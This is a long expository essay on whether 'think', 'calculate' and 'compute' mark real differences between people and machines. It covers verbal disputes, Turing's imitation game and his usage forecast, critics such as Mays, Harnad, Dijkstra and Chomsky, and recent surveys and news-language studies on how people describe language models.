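# Thinking, Computing and Calculating: Whether the Words Mark Real Differences Between People and Machines

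## What people disagree about when they ask whether machines think

Whether machines can think is a question in the philosophy of mind and the study of artificial intelligence. People have asked it about mechanical calculators, chess programs and, more recently, language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some say that machines already think, while others say that no machine of the present kind does. Some have long suspected that the two sides disagree only about the word "think". The mathematician Alan Turing had something like this in mind in 1950 when he proposed replacing the question with a test. The suspicion is hard to assess by considering "think" alone, because people readily apply two related words, "calculate" and "compute", to machines.

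Suppose a woman and a pocket calculator each multiply 25 by 20. The woman doubles 25, adds a zero and gets 500. The calculator takes the two numbers from its keys and displays 500. Most English speakers would say that both calculated the answer. "Computed" also fits both, although it now sounds a little old-fashioned when applied to a person. If someone interrupts the woman, she can reply that she is thinking and nobody will correct her, but it would be odd to say that the calculator was thinking in the instant before the digits appeared. A lack of power does not seem to be the reason. Adrian Brockless points out in *Thought, Consciousness, Brains and Machines* that some machines carry out far more complex computations than people can, and that we still do not credit them with thought.

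This is the starting point of an exchange between a philosopher and a computer scientist, Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), which they first presented at a conference in 1991. The trouble is that three sentences, each of which sounds true, cannot all be true together:

- Calculating is thinking.
- The pocket calculator calculates.
- The pocket calculator does not think.

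Anyone who accepts two of the three claims has to reject the third or show that a word changes its meaning between claims.

There is a little evidence about how people write about AI. News From The States reported on a study in which Mackiewicz and colleagues at Iowa State University searched news writing for verbs such as "learns", "means" and "understands" next to "AI" or "ChatGPT". The pairings were rarer than earlier research and opinion pieces had led the team to expect. That fits the reluctance to use "think", but writers can avoid a word out of caution without believing it is false.

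### The three words in the dictionary

The leading sense of *think* in Dictionary.com's entry requires a conscious mind that to some extent reasons, remembers experiences and makes rational decisions. Most of the other senses are single activities, such as holding an opinion ("I think so"), coming up with a plan, calling a phone number to mind or working a problem out. The woman multiplying 25 by 20 thinks in the leading sense and in at least one of the others. Most people would say the calculator doesn't think in the leading sense, but people disagree about whether it "works a problem out".

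The same entry has a separate sense for devices, especially computers: using artificial intelligence to perform an activity "analogous to human thought". So English speakers now use the verb of machines often enough for lexicographers to record it. But an activity can be analogous to thought without being thought, and this sense leaves the question where it was. The Collins English Dictionary, which Dictionary.com reprints, has being "capable of conscious thought", with the example "man is the only animal that thinks". (Many cat owners would object.)

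One sense of *think* in the American Heritage Dictionary is to use one's reason, as in forming ideas, "drawing inferences, and using judgment". The wording leaves unclear whether a thinker must do all of this or whether drawing inferences would be enough. Hauser and Rapaport disagree on this point about another dictionary, Webster's New Collegiate, where Hauser found fourteen verbs under "think", including "judge", "reason", "intend", "infer" and "decide". Hauser takes the list to mean that doing any one of these is thinking, just as having any one animal on a list of pets makes you a pet owner. Rapaport takes it to mean that a thinker does all of them, and adds that a dictionary that only describes usage should carry no weight in a philosophical argument. Rapaport is right at least that we cannot choose between the two readings from the list alone.

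"Calculate" and "compute" are simpler. Merriam-Webster's core sense of "calculate" is to determine something by mathematical processes, though one can also calculate the likelihood of success by practical judgement. Dictionary.com includes a regional American use in which the verb just means "to think" or "to guess". Merriam-Webster defines "compute" in nearly the same way as "calculate", as determining something, especially by mathematical means, and also as doing so with a computer. Computer scientists use "compute" in a stricter sense, which goes back to work by Turing in 1936. Both verbs were in English before 1600, when people calculated with pen or counters, and "calculate" comes from the Latin word for a pebble on a counting board. According to Dictionary.com, "compute" goes back to the Latin *putare*, "to think", but this is not evidence that computers think, since the meanings of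 words drift a long way from their origins.

The mathematical senses make no mention of a mind, which may be why people extend them to machines so easily. But they leave unclear who does the determining. When a person computes pi "by means of a computer", the natural reading is that the person computes and the machine is an instrument, like a pen. Someone could use this reading to argue that a pocket calculator does not calculate.

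### Verbal disputes

Many suspect that the disagreement over whether machines think is what philosophers call a verbal dispute, which exists only because the parties use a word differently. They agree on the facts that interest them and differ only on how to describe those facts. The standard example comes from the American philosopher William James, in the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907).

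James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, with a man on the opposite side. The man runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the party was evenly split over whether he goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if they mean being to the north of it, then to the east, south, west and north again. He does not if they mean being in front of it, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time.

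One or two of the campers called this an evasion and said they meant plain English "round". Their objection has some force, and people raise the same one about "think", arguing that the word already has a meaning, so a calculator either thinks or does not. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers responds by supposing that the campers are right. Suppose both sides use "go round" exactly as other English speakers do, and that this use has a single meaning. Then one side has said something false, but their mistake is about English, since both sides still know where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Chalmers therefore counts a dispute as verbal whenever it arises wholly because the parties disagree, perhaps without noticing, about what some expression means, even if a dictionary could show that one side is correct.

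On this definition, only a dispute can be verbal, not a sentence by itself. Chalmers notes that if the campers had agreed about the going round but disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence would have been factual. So two engineers who agree about everything a machine does may have a verbal dispute over "machines think", while two philosophers who disagree about what it does may have a factual one. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly factual. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when two people endorse the same sentence but mean different things by it.

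### The elimination test

It is often hard to find out what someone means by a word, because most words have no neat definition and people are not good at producing one on demand. Chalmers's check, which he calls the method of elimination, does not require definitions.

1. Ban the suspect word, together with any undisputed synonyms.
2. In the vocabulary that remains, look for a sentence over which the parties still disagree. The disagreement must be about more than words, and it must be part of the original quarrel.
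3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception for very basic words.

A new sentence is "part of the original quarrel" if, roughly, reasonable parties who came to agree on whether it is true or false would then agree that the old sentence is true or false as well. Their agreement must carry over for reasons that don't depend on the meaning of the banned word. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should choose their terms to suit science, but that second disagreement does not count, because it bears on Pluto only by way of what "planet" should mean. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the parties repeat the test on that word.

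In the squirrel case, the campers have to give up "go round" and anything like "circle". Both sides agree that the man was at some point to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west of it, and that he was never behind its back. They will also agree on any other question about where the two were and which way they faced, so the dispute was wholly verbal. In a murder trial, the prosecution and defence still disagree about whether the accused used the knife after they give up the word "murderer", so their dispute is not wholly verbal.

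In the multiplication case, two people who avoid the word "think" may agree about the keys, the circuits and the 500 on the display, and still disagree about whether the numeral "25" means anything to the calculator. A short essay on Edge, a website for scientists and philosophers, also sets the word aside. It finds little depth in the question of whether computers' information processing deserves to be called "thinking", and asks instead whether people and computers do categorically different things. It argues that they do. Someone who meets a mountain lion on a hike has a rush of thoughts and a rush of fear, and according to the essay a single process, both cognitive and emotional, underlies the two. The essay finds no good evidence of such a process in machines. This psychology may be wrong, and it is less clear how it applies to multiplying 25 by 20, where feeling seems to play little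 part, but people can dispute the claim without using the word "think".

Chalmers calls his variant for disputes of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones, one for each definition. Let "thinks₁" mean doing at least one of the activities in Webster's list, and "thinks₂" mean being able to do all of them. If both parties agree that the calculator thinks₁ but does not think₂, they disagree only about how to use the word "thinks". But if one of them denies that it even thinks₁, because it does not really multiply, they still have a dispute, which is now about multiplying.

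Cohnitz writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. Chalmers agrees for most cases but makes an exception where something depends on the word itself. Courts have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and calling an act "torture" already condemns it. On this account, the astronomers who argued over Pluto were arguing about what "planet" ought to mean given its role in science and culture, which is a question one can get right or wrong. "Think" may well be a word of this sort, since how people treat a thing tends to depend on whether it thinks.

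### Where the test gives out

The exception for basic words arises because a language can run out of other words for stating a disagreement. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If that word is banned, its speakers cannot state any disagreement about height, even though they may really have one. He argues that the same thing happens in English with a few words such as "conscious", "ought" and "exist". Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious can switch to saying that mice "have experiences", or that there is "something it is like" to be a mouse, but these are only variants of the banned word. If the variants are banned too, the two people may agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and have no way left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute. The test cannot distinguish it from a verbal dispute, so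 the parties need some other argument to show that they disagree about more than words.

Someone could abuse this idea by declaring any favourite word to be bedrock, but Chalmers thinks the claim is rarely legitimate. For example, if two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle and still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". Philosophers disagree even about whether "conscious" is bedrock. Daniel Dennett holds that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, while Chalmers thinks a real question remains.

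In many of its uses, "think" looks more like "car" than like "ought", and banning the word does no harm. But the leading sense in Dictionary.com includes consciousness, and a person who means "think" in that sense will turn to "conscious" as soon as "think" is banned. The test may stop working at that point. Something similar could happen with intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief is about its subject. Chalmers expects some philosophers to count concepts of this kind as bedrock too, and leaves the matter open.

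### Three views

On the decision view, whether machines "think" is a choice about extending a word. The linguist Noam Chomsky calls questions such as whether a computer is playing chess or doing long division "questions of decision, not fact". Speakers can accept or reject the wider, metaphorical usage, and no discovery about the machine would show that they had chosen wrongly.

According to the real-difference view, the ordinary distinctions between thinking, calculating and computing mark differences that would remain even if we redefined the words. Hauser reports that the philosopher Fred Dretske denies that pocket calculators really add or multiply. In Dretske's view, a person's words get their meaning from being causally connected, through the senses, to the things they stand for, and a computer's symbols have no such connections.

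The extension view is that the words, with their current meanings, are literally true of some machines. Hauser argues that a pocket calculator calculates and therefore thinks, in the same sense as a person but to a far smaller extent. Hauser attributes the common intuition that calculators don't think to theory, and perhaps theology, and compares it to Descartes's conviction that oysters have no souls.

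## Turing's replacement question and his prediction about usage

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing writes that the discussion should start with definitions of "machine" and "think", which might reflect how people normally use the words, but he considers relying on normal use dangerous. If common use settles what "think" means, it is hard to avoid concluding that we should find out whether machines think by taking a statistical survey, such as a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. Instead of defining the words, he replaces the question with another, which he describes as closely related and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words".

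The argument skips the step between learning what a word means and finding out whether it applies. A survey of usage could show what English speakers mean by "acid", but a chemist would still have to test the liquid in the bottle. In the same way, someone could take the meaning of "think" from common use and then examine the machine. Turing's worry is more serious for "think", though, because ordinary use leaves it unclear what the examiner should look for.

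### The imitation game

Turing's replacement question is about a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can also insist that he is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

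Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part and the machine plays against him. Some commentators have concluded from the first version of the game that the computer must pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely, since Turing said in a 1952 broadcast that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland uses the game between the man and the woman as the benchmark, so a machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does.

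Turing admits only digital computers to the game, and he asks about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed in 1950. Because any digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other, he can reduce the question to whether one particular computer, given more storage, more speed and the right program, could play the game well.

The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's example, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not mention the error, but he says later that a machine would make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away.

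### A meaningless question and nine objections

Turing says he believes the original question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", a remark that Chomsky, who treats such questions as matters of decision, likes to cite. But the remark comes in "Contrary Views on the Main Question", a part of the paper that fills nearly half of it and answers nine objections to thinking machines. It seems odd to defend an answer at such length if the question is meaningless. One objection is that God gives souls only to people. Another appeals to the limits that Gödel, Turing and others had proved for logical systems and computers, and the last is about extrasensory perception.

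The objections Turing answers have different targets. According to the mathematical objection, any given computer must answer some questions wrongly or not at all. This bears on whether a machine could do well in the game, and Turing expects most people who raise it to accept the game as a basis for discussion. The argument from consciousness denies that success in the game would be enough, so Turing has to answer it to defend replacing the original question with the game. He admits that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", since people will disagree about whether the new question is a fair substitute.

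Turing calls the original question "meaningless", which is hard to reconcile with one passage in the paper. He considers the objection that the game is unfair to machines because a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. He calls this a very strong objection, and replies only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. But if we could be right to describe a machine as thinking even though it loses the game, the original question must have some meaning. Turing may have meant only that the question was too vague to investigate, which fits the rest of the paper better.

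### What the game was for

Copeland finds no evidence in Turing's text for the common claim that he defined thinking, or intelligence, as success in the game. Copeland quotes versions of this claim from the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French. Turing wrote of a "criterion" for thinking, and in 1952 he said he was not trying to give a definition. The passage about unfairness also counts against the claim, because it allows for a machine that thinks but loses, which would be impossible if "thinking" just meant winning. Copeland takes success to be arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Similarly, breathing spontaneously is sufficient for being alive but not necessary, since a patient on a ventilator is also alive.

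The distinction matters for an objection that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published in 1956. They imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible course of a conversation. It would pass the test just by looking up its answers, and most people would not call that thinking. The example refutes a definition of thinking as passing the test, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. Copeland argues that it does not refute a claim about the actual world, where the table would be too large to store or to search in a reasonable time. He finds no sign that Turing claimed more than that.

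Others read the paper similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* takes the claim to be that a machine's success would give us good reason to suppose it has intelligence of our kind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, say that Turing never made success a logically sufficient condition for thought and wanted a comparison of performance that people could actually carry out. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper more as "propaganda" than as deep philosophy. Turing read passages aloud to him with a smile, and sometimes a giggle.

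Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, instead reads the game as a description of how people come to take something as intelligent. Turing had written in 1948 that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. Rapaport compares the interrogator to a judge in a cooking competition who may mark a dish down because of a dislike of blue cheese. If intelligence is nothing more than such responses, it makes sense that Turing would call the original question meaningless. But then it is hard to see what he could have meant by a machine that ought to count as thinking and still fails to convince the interrogator, so on this point the text supports Copeland's reading.

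### Mays and Harnad against the replacement

The philosopher Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), grants that the difficulty vanishes on Turing's definition, but only because that definition has little in common with what we normally mean by "thinking". Mays argues that what matters is how people use the word today, not how they may use it in the year 2000. He could not run a Gallup survey, so he consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". Mays associates thinking with a private life of feeling and experience, and he believes most ordinary people do too. He says that if a machine announced that it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

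The best reply is that Turing proposed to investigate something else rather than redefine "thinking". His proposal therefore differs from what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one. Mays also gets little support from the dictionary. If "machine" means something without consciousness, then a conscious machine is impossible only by definition, like a married bachelor. We could call the device in the laboratory something else and still ask whether it is conscious. Mays partly concedes this when he calls the puzzle one "of our own making" and suggests the neutral word "artifice".

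Part of the objection still applies when both words are dropped. Turing imagines a machine that discusses a sonnet intelligently and explains why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Mays points out that such answers might come from thoughts and feelings, but also from a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters. Turing had already replied that we face the same problem with other people. We could be certain that someone else thinks only by being that person, and we avoid endless argument by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Mays answers that we needn't demand certainty, because we can know other minds indirectly. So the two still disagree about whether good conversation is as strong a sign of inner experience in a computer as it is in a person, and they can argue about that without the word "think". Turing doubted that anyone had to solve the mysteries of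 consciousness to answer his question, which is fair for the new question but not for the old one as Mays understood it.

In *The Annotation Game*, a running commentary on Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2008) objects that Turing "starts on an equivocation". Turing asks whether machines can think, then considers whether they can do what thinkers do. Anyone can observe what a machine does, but thinking is an internal state that each of us knows from our own case. So even if a machine did everything a thinker does, whether it thinks would still be an open question.

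"Equivocation" is too strong a word, because equivocating means using an expression in two senses as if it had only one. Turing announces that he is changing the question and expects people to object. Harnad also accepts much of the change. He argues that nobody can define thinking before finding out how thinkers do it, so "thinking is as thinking does" will serve as a working rule for science. But he wants a test that covers more of what people do. A machine that can only exchange text cannot go outside to see whether the moon is visible, or dig up truffles and describe how it found them. Harnad would ask for a robot whose performance nobody could tell from a person's, even over a lifetime.

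Harnad also complains that Turing brings back the Gallup poll by counting how many interrogators the machine fools. But interrogators make identifications that are either right or wrong, unlike people polled for their opinions about a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the success rate Turing mentions is part of his forecast for the year 2000, and anyone can set a stricter one without changing the test.

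### The forecast for the end of the century

Turing made two forecasts. The first was that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the machine then working at Manchester. The second forecast was that by the end of the century, "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

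The first forecast did not come true by Turing's deadline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs entered around 2000 for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, came nowhere near Turing's standard, and unsubtle questions exposed them all. Recent writers on the second forecast judge it by current usage, a quarter of a century after the deadline.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argued in the New York Times in November 2025 that Turing's prediction has come true. In *A.I. Is on Its Way to Something Even More Remarkable Than Intelligence*, she compares AI with digital photography. In her view, machine intelligence is still intelligence, just as a picture taken without film is still a photograph. She cites a 2024 YouGov poll in which a clear majority of American adults said that computers are already more intelligent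 than people or soon will be. That majority includes people who only expect it to happen, and the poll was about the word "intelligent", not "thinking". Montero also expects to be contradicted. She concedes in her second sentence that some readers may dismiss the claim, although she adds that the doubters are dwindling.

The comparison with photography is only partly apt. When cameras began to record light with electronic sensors instead of film, people kept calling the results photographs without causing confusion. But people agreed about what a digital camera does, while those who argue about AI often disagree about what it does, such as whether it understands the text it produces. A change in how people use words would not settle that disagreement.

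Montero foresees the objection that all this is a verbal trick. She replies that concepts change as we learn, a point she makes about "conscious" but applies to "intelligent" too. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists revised the concept after they discovered the electron in 1897 and the nucleus in 1911. She is right that this was more than a change of words. But physicists had learned that the things they already called atoms have parts. Counting AI as intelligent adds new members to a class, and the atom example does not show whether they belong there.

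Rapaport thinks that "the use of words" has changed as Turing predicted, but that "general educated opinion" has not. The public now has the computer that science fiction promised, one that can talk, answer questions and keep people company. Rapaport calls users who take it at face value "credulous" judges, and he thinks it safe to say that most people no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms. He calls the experts "incredulous" judges, who ask whether cognition as a whole is computable. As of January 2026, Rapaport held that AI systems still lacked important features of intelligence, though he sees no scientific reason why they must always lack them.

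The distinction is useful, but Rapaport's evidence for the first half is mostly about what people do rather than what they say. Someone can ask a chatbot for advice every day without saying that it thinks, just as people rely on a railway timetable without saying that it thinks. The claim that machines think may also stop sounding like a contradiction in terms long before people stop disputing it.

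### What people say and write

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. The results were weighted to match the population and have a margin of error of about four points. 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same, so most were willing to compare AI with people at thinking. But the question presupposes that AI thinks to some degree, and a respondent who denied this would presumably have had to say "worse" or give no opinion.

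The other answers may reflect respondents' politics more than their views of computers. Respondents rated AI better at thinking than Donald Trump by 52% to 19%, and better than Joe Biden by 51% to 17%. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only person on the list whom more people placed above AI than below it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put AI ahead of most of the public figures, but Democrats were more likely to put it ahead of Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk.

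Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about separate abilities in a more careful study, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They had 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI rate language models on forty capacities in November 2024, using a seven-point scale. In August 2025, they asked another 604 people about ten of the forty. They used a statistical method to group capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. "Doing computations" fell into one group with "reasoning about things", "knowing things", "remembering things" and "having intelligence". "Having thoughts" fell into another, with free will, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness.

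The first group averaged 5.58 in 2024 and 5.22 in 2025, and the second stayed at about 2.2. These are group averages, so they do not show the score for "having thoughts" alone. They fit neither a simple "yes" nor a simple "no" to Turing's question, because people readily credited language models with reasoning and knowing, which dictionaries and philosophers often count as kinds of thinking, but much less readily with the mental life that "having thoughts" seems to suggest. The fall in the first group's average also conflicts with the idea that usage moves steadily in Turing's direction.

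The ratings also shift easily. Chen and colleagues showed most participants a video of under five minutes presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In the 2024 study, people who saw the companion version gave higher ratings for both groups of capacities than other participants. It is also unclear whether such ratings express beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that people who call a chatbot conscious may only be endorsing a form of words, and the same doubt applies to "knows" and "reasons".

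Studies of news writing look at the words people choose when nobody has asked them a question. In the Iowa State study described earlier, humanizing verbs were rare, and News From The States adds that when Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune read "learns" in context, even that verb did not always treat the technology as a person. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* also found few explicitly mental descriptions. It draws on 18,032 articles published by 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. The researchers coded by hand 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. Of the articles about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms. The share differed between outlets but not between regions of the world.

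Journalists seem to have accepted AI as a speaker more readily than as a thinker. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that expressions such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common after ChatGPT appeared. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how closely wording about a technology resembles wording about people, and found a closer resemblance in news headlines than in research abstracts. The top verbs in the headlines that scored highest included "say", "beat" and "fool", but not "think". Freire and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as an agent, and they suspect that such grammar encourages readers to imagine a mind. It may, although people also say that a clock says noon without imagining that the clock has a mind.

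Specialists also use human-like wording for machines. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied the same measure to 41,836 abstracts of research on language technology. Human-like wording was rarest in older fields such as syntax and semantics. Some of the highest-scoring verbs were the usual terms for discussing language models, so a high score may reflect a field's jargon more than any belief about machines.

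Taken literally, Turing's forecast has come only partly true. People can now say that machines reason or know things with little objection, but most still seem unwilling to say that machines "have thoughts". In the study of 15 news outlets, only about 6% of the sentences about language models contained a negation that denied them agency. However, so few articles described the models in mental terms that there were few such claims to deny.

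If everyone came to say that machines think, they might have widened the word's meaning, as happened with "photograph" and earlier with "computer", which once meant a person. A speaker in 2050 who said that machines think would then not be contradicting Mays, who denied it in an older sense. Or people might have kept the word's meaning and changed their minds about machines. Researchers could not tell which had happened by counting sentences. They would have to ask what else people expect of a thing they say is thinking, as Chen and colleagues began to do. People who had changed their minds could also be mistaken, just as a chemist in John Dalton's time would have been wrong to call atoms indivisible, even though few would have contradicted him.

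## Whether submarines swim

People who find Turing's question empty often compare it with whether submarines can swim. People already know what submarines do and see no need to research whether it counts as swimming. But people draw different conclusions from the comparison. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it to argue that the question of thinking machines has no bearing on computing science. Chomsky uses it to argue that the question has no factual answer. In a popular version, people argue that a machine can be a great achievement whether or not it thinks. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

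### Dijkstra on the business of computing science

The remark comes from Dijkstra's *The threats to computing science* (1984), a keynote address to a regional conference of the Association for Computing Machinery in Austin, Texas. It takes up half a sentence in a talk about something else. Dijkstra had noticed that he could usually tell at a glance which part of the world a computing paper came from, although researchers everywhere used the same few machines and programming languages and wrote in English. He argued that the young field's subject had been unclear, so the demands of the surrounding society easily shaped it. He partly blamed the founders. John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question he called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

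Dijkstra explained what he meant by "relevant" in the rest of the talk. He saw a programmable computer as a handy device for carrying out any mechanism anyone can think of. For him, the hard part was thinking of mechanisms without getting lost in complexities of our own making, and this was the proper business of computing science. Whether the finished device thinks makes no difference to that work. He was just as rude about a company that advertised "Thought Processors", because he believed such talk hid the difficulty of programming from the public.

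The remark often circulates in a different form. In the University of Scranton's *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)*, the question about computers is "no more interesting than the question of whether a submarine can swim". In a version posted to a mailing list in August 2002, the month Dijkstra died, the one question is simply "like" the other. In a reply titled *on subs and witticism*, palma (2002) suggested that the comparison was really Chomsky's. Dijkstra's talk is sixteen years older than the book in which Chomsky sets out his argument, but that does not prove who thought of the comparison first.

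The change from "relevant" to "interesting" matters because many interesting questions are irrelevant to a given job. A naval engineer, for example, may be fascinated by whether octopuses dream but never need the answer at work. Dijkstra seems to have kept to his original point in a later note on the comparison, which van Tuyl (2012) translated under the title *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*.

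Dijkstra's argument therefore leaves open whether the question about machines has an answer, as the one about octopuses presumably does. It also leaves open whether the words matter, though he plainly thought they did. In another keynote, *Computing Science* (1999), he called treating inanimate objects as people "a symptom of professional immaturity" in science. He blamed the "rampant anthropomorphism" of the 1950s for the false hope that a wordy, English-like language such as COBOL would solve the programming problem. If he was right, calling machines thinkers can do practical harm even if nothing in computing science depends on whether they think.

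### Chomsky's argument, step by step

Chomsky's argument in *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000) is about the question itself. It runs roughly as follows.

1. In ordinary English, we say that people think, play chess and do long division.
2. We do not say this of parts of people. A woman thinks and her brain does not, although it provides the mechanisms that let her think. Her brain no more does long division than it goes for a walk.
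3. Anyone who says that a brain or a machine thinks is therefore extending the word beyond its ordinary use.
4. Speakers extend some verbs and not others, and no discovery forces them to. In English, planes fly but comets do not, and submarines set sail but do not swim. Speakers differ about space shuttles.
5. Whether machines think is therefore "a matter of decision" about whether to adopt a metaphorical usage, and there is nothing to debate.

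He is blunter in a talk with a transcript on Amara, a subtitling website. If you want to call what submarines do swimming, they swim, and if you don't, they don't. He adds that people fly in Japanese, or so somebody told him. (The Japanese verb *tobu* covers jumping as well as flying.)

Step 2 is more or less right about English, but it gives little support to step 3. Many verbs apply to a whole but not to its parts. For example, we say that a car overtakes a lorry, not that its gearbox does. A computer is not a part of a person, so we can't infer from the fact that brains don't think whether "think" already applies to computers. Hauser, who holds that pocket calculators literally calculate and therefore think, would reject step 3.

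The examples in step 4 show that usage can go either way, but not that it is random. A plane stays up by moving through air, as a bird does, while a comet falls round the Sun through almost empty space. That is at least a reason to say that planes fly and comets don't. Once speakers have settled on a usage, whether something flies becomes a factual question. It is true in English that planes fly, and someone who said that ostriches fly would be wrong about ostriches.

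The blog post *Fair play for machines* (2013) objects to the word "decision" because nobody deliberately decides such things. Turing expected attitudes to machines to change over decades, and the post compares this to the change in attitudes to homosexuality, which came too late for him. Chomsky could reply that millions of speakers can make a choice gradually, without agreeing on it together. The post makes a better point about fairness, which is that Turing, as it reads him, wanted people to judge machines by the standards they already apply to one another. If so, a decision about "think" can be fair or unfair, even if no fact about the machine settles it.

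The post's own example is less convincing. The post argues that everyone judges the quiz champion Ken Jennings to be intelligent because he wins at *Jeopardy!*, so we should also treat IBM's Watson program as intelligent, since it beat him. But when a person wins a quiz, we take it as a sign of many other abilities, such as chatting about the answers afterwards. Someone who applied the same standard to Watson would want to check for those abilities too.

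### A test that Chomsky counts as science

Chomsky thinks some questions about machines and minds are about more than words. In the same passage of *New Horizons*, he compares the modern debate unfavourably with one from the seventeenth century.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved like a person, and described two ways to tell it apart from a real person. The first was to talk to it. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and might even ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that it is hurt when you touch it in another. But he held that no machine could vary its words enough to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was to try it on many different tasks. He thought a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because it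 would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, while people can use reason in any situation.

Descartes's follower Géraud de Cordemoy turned the language test into a test for other minds in general. He concluded that if something passes the hardest experiments I can devise to find out whether it expresses and understands new thoughts as I do, I would be unreasonable to doubt that it has a mind like mine.

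Chomsky calls Descartes's test for a mind ordinary science, like using litmus paper to test for acid. Unlike the question "Can machines think?", the test rested on a theory. Descartes believed that bodies work like clockwork and that clockwork could not produce free and fitting speech, so something else, a mind, must produce it. The test looked for such speech as evidence of a mind, and nobody could change the result by redefining the word "mind".

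The theory could also be wrong. If a machine passed the test, either it had a mind in Descartes's sense or a mechanism alone could do more than he thought. Few users of language models have concluded that the models have immaterial souls, even though the models now reply to the meaning of almost anything people type.

This example also limits Chomsky's argument about decision. When Descartes says "this thing has a mind", he is stating a factual hypothesis, because he has an account of what minds are and do. The same should hold for anyone today who has a definite account of thinking, even a mistaken one. Chomsky's argument works best against people who ask whether machines think without having such an account.

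In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) follows Chomsky in asking why so many people, including academics, saw something human in AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Carchidi attributes this partly to "methodological dualism", the irrational double standard of studying the human mind differently from other natural systems, which people then carry over to machines.

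### What engineers need to know

The best-known textbook version is in Russell and Norvig's *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They call the question of whether machines can think "ill-defined" and compare it with whether machines can fly or swim. Most people say that planes fly and that boats and submarines don't swim, but neither answer affects the work of aeronautical and naval engineers or the people who use what they build. According to Russell and Norvig, the answers come mostly from English usage, in which "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body, while "fly" has no such restriction. The usage of "think" is unsettled because thinking machines had been a practical possibility for only about fifty years when they wrote.

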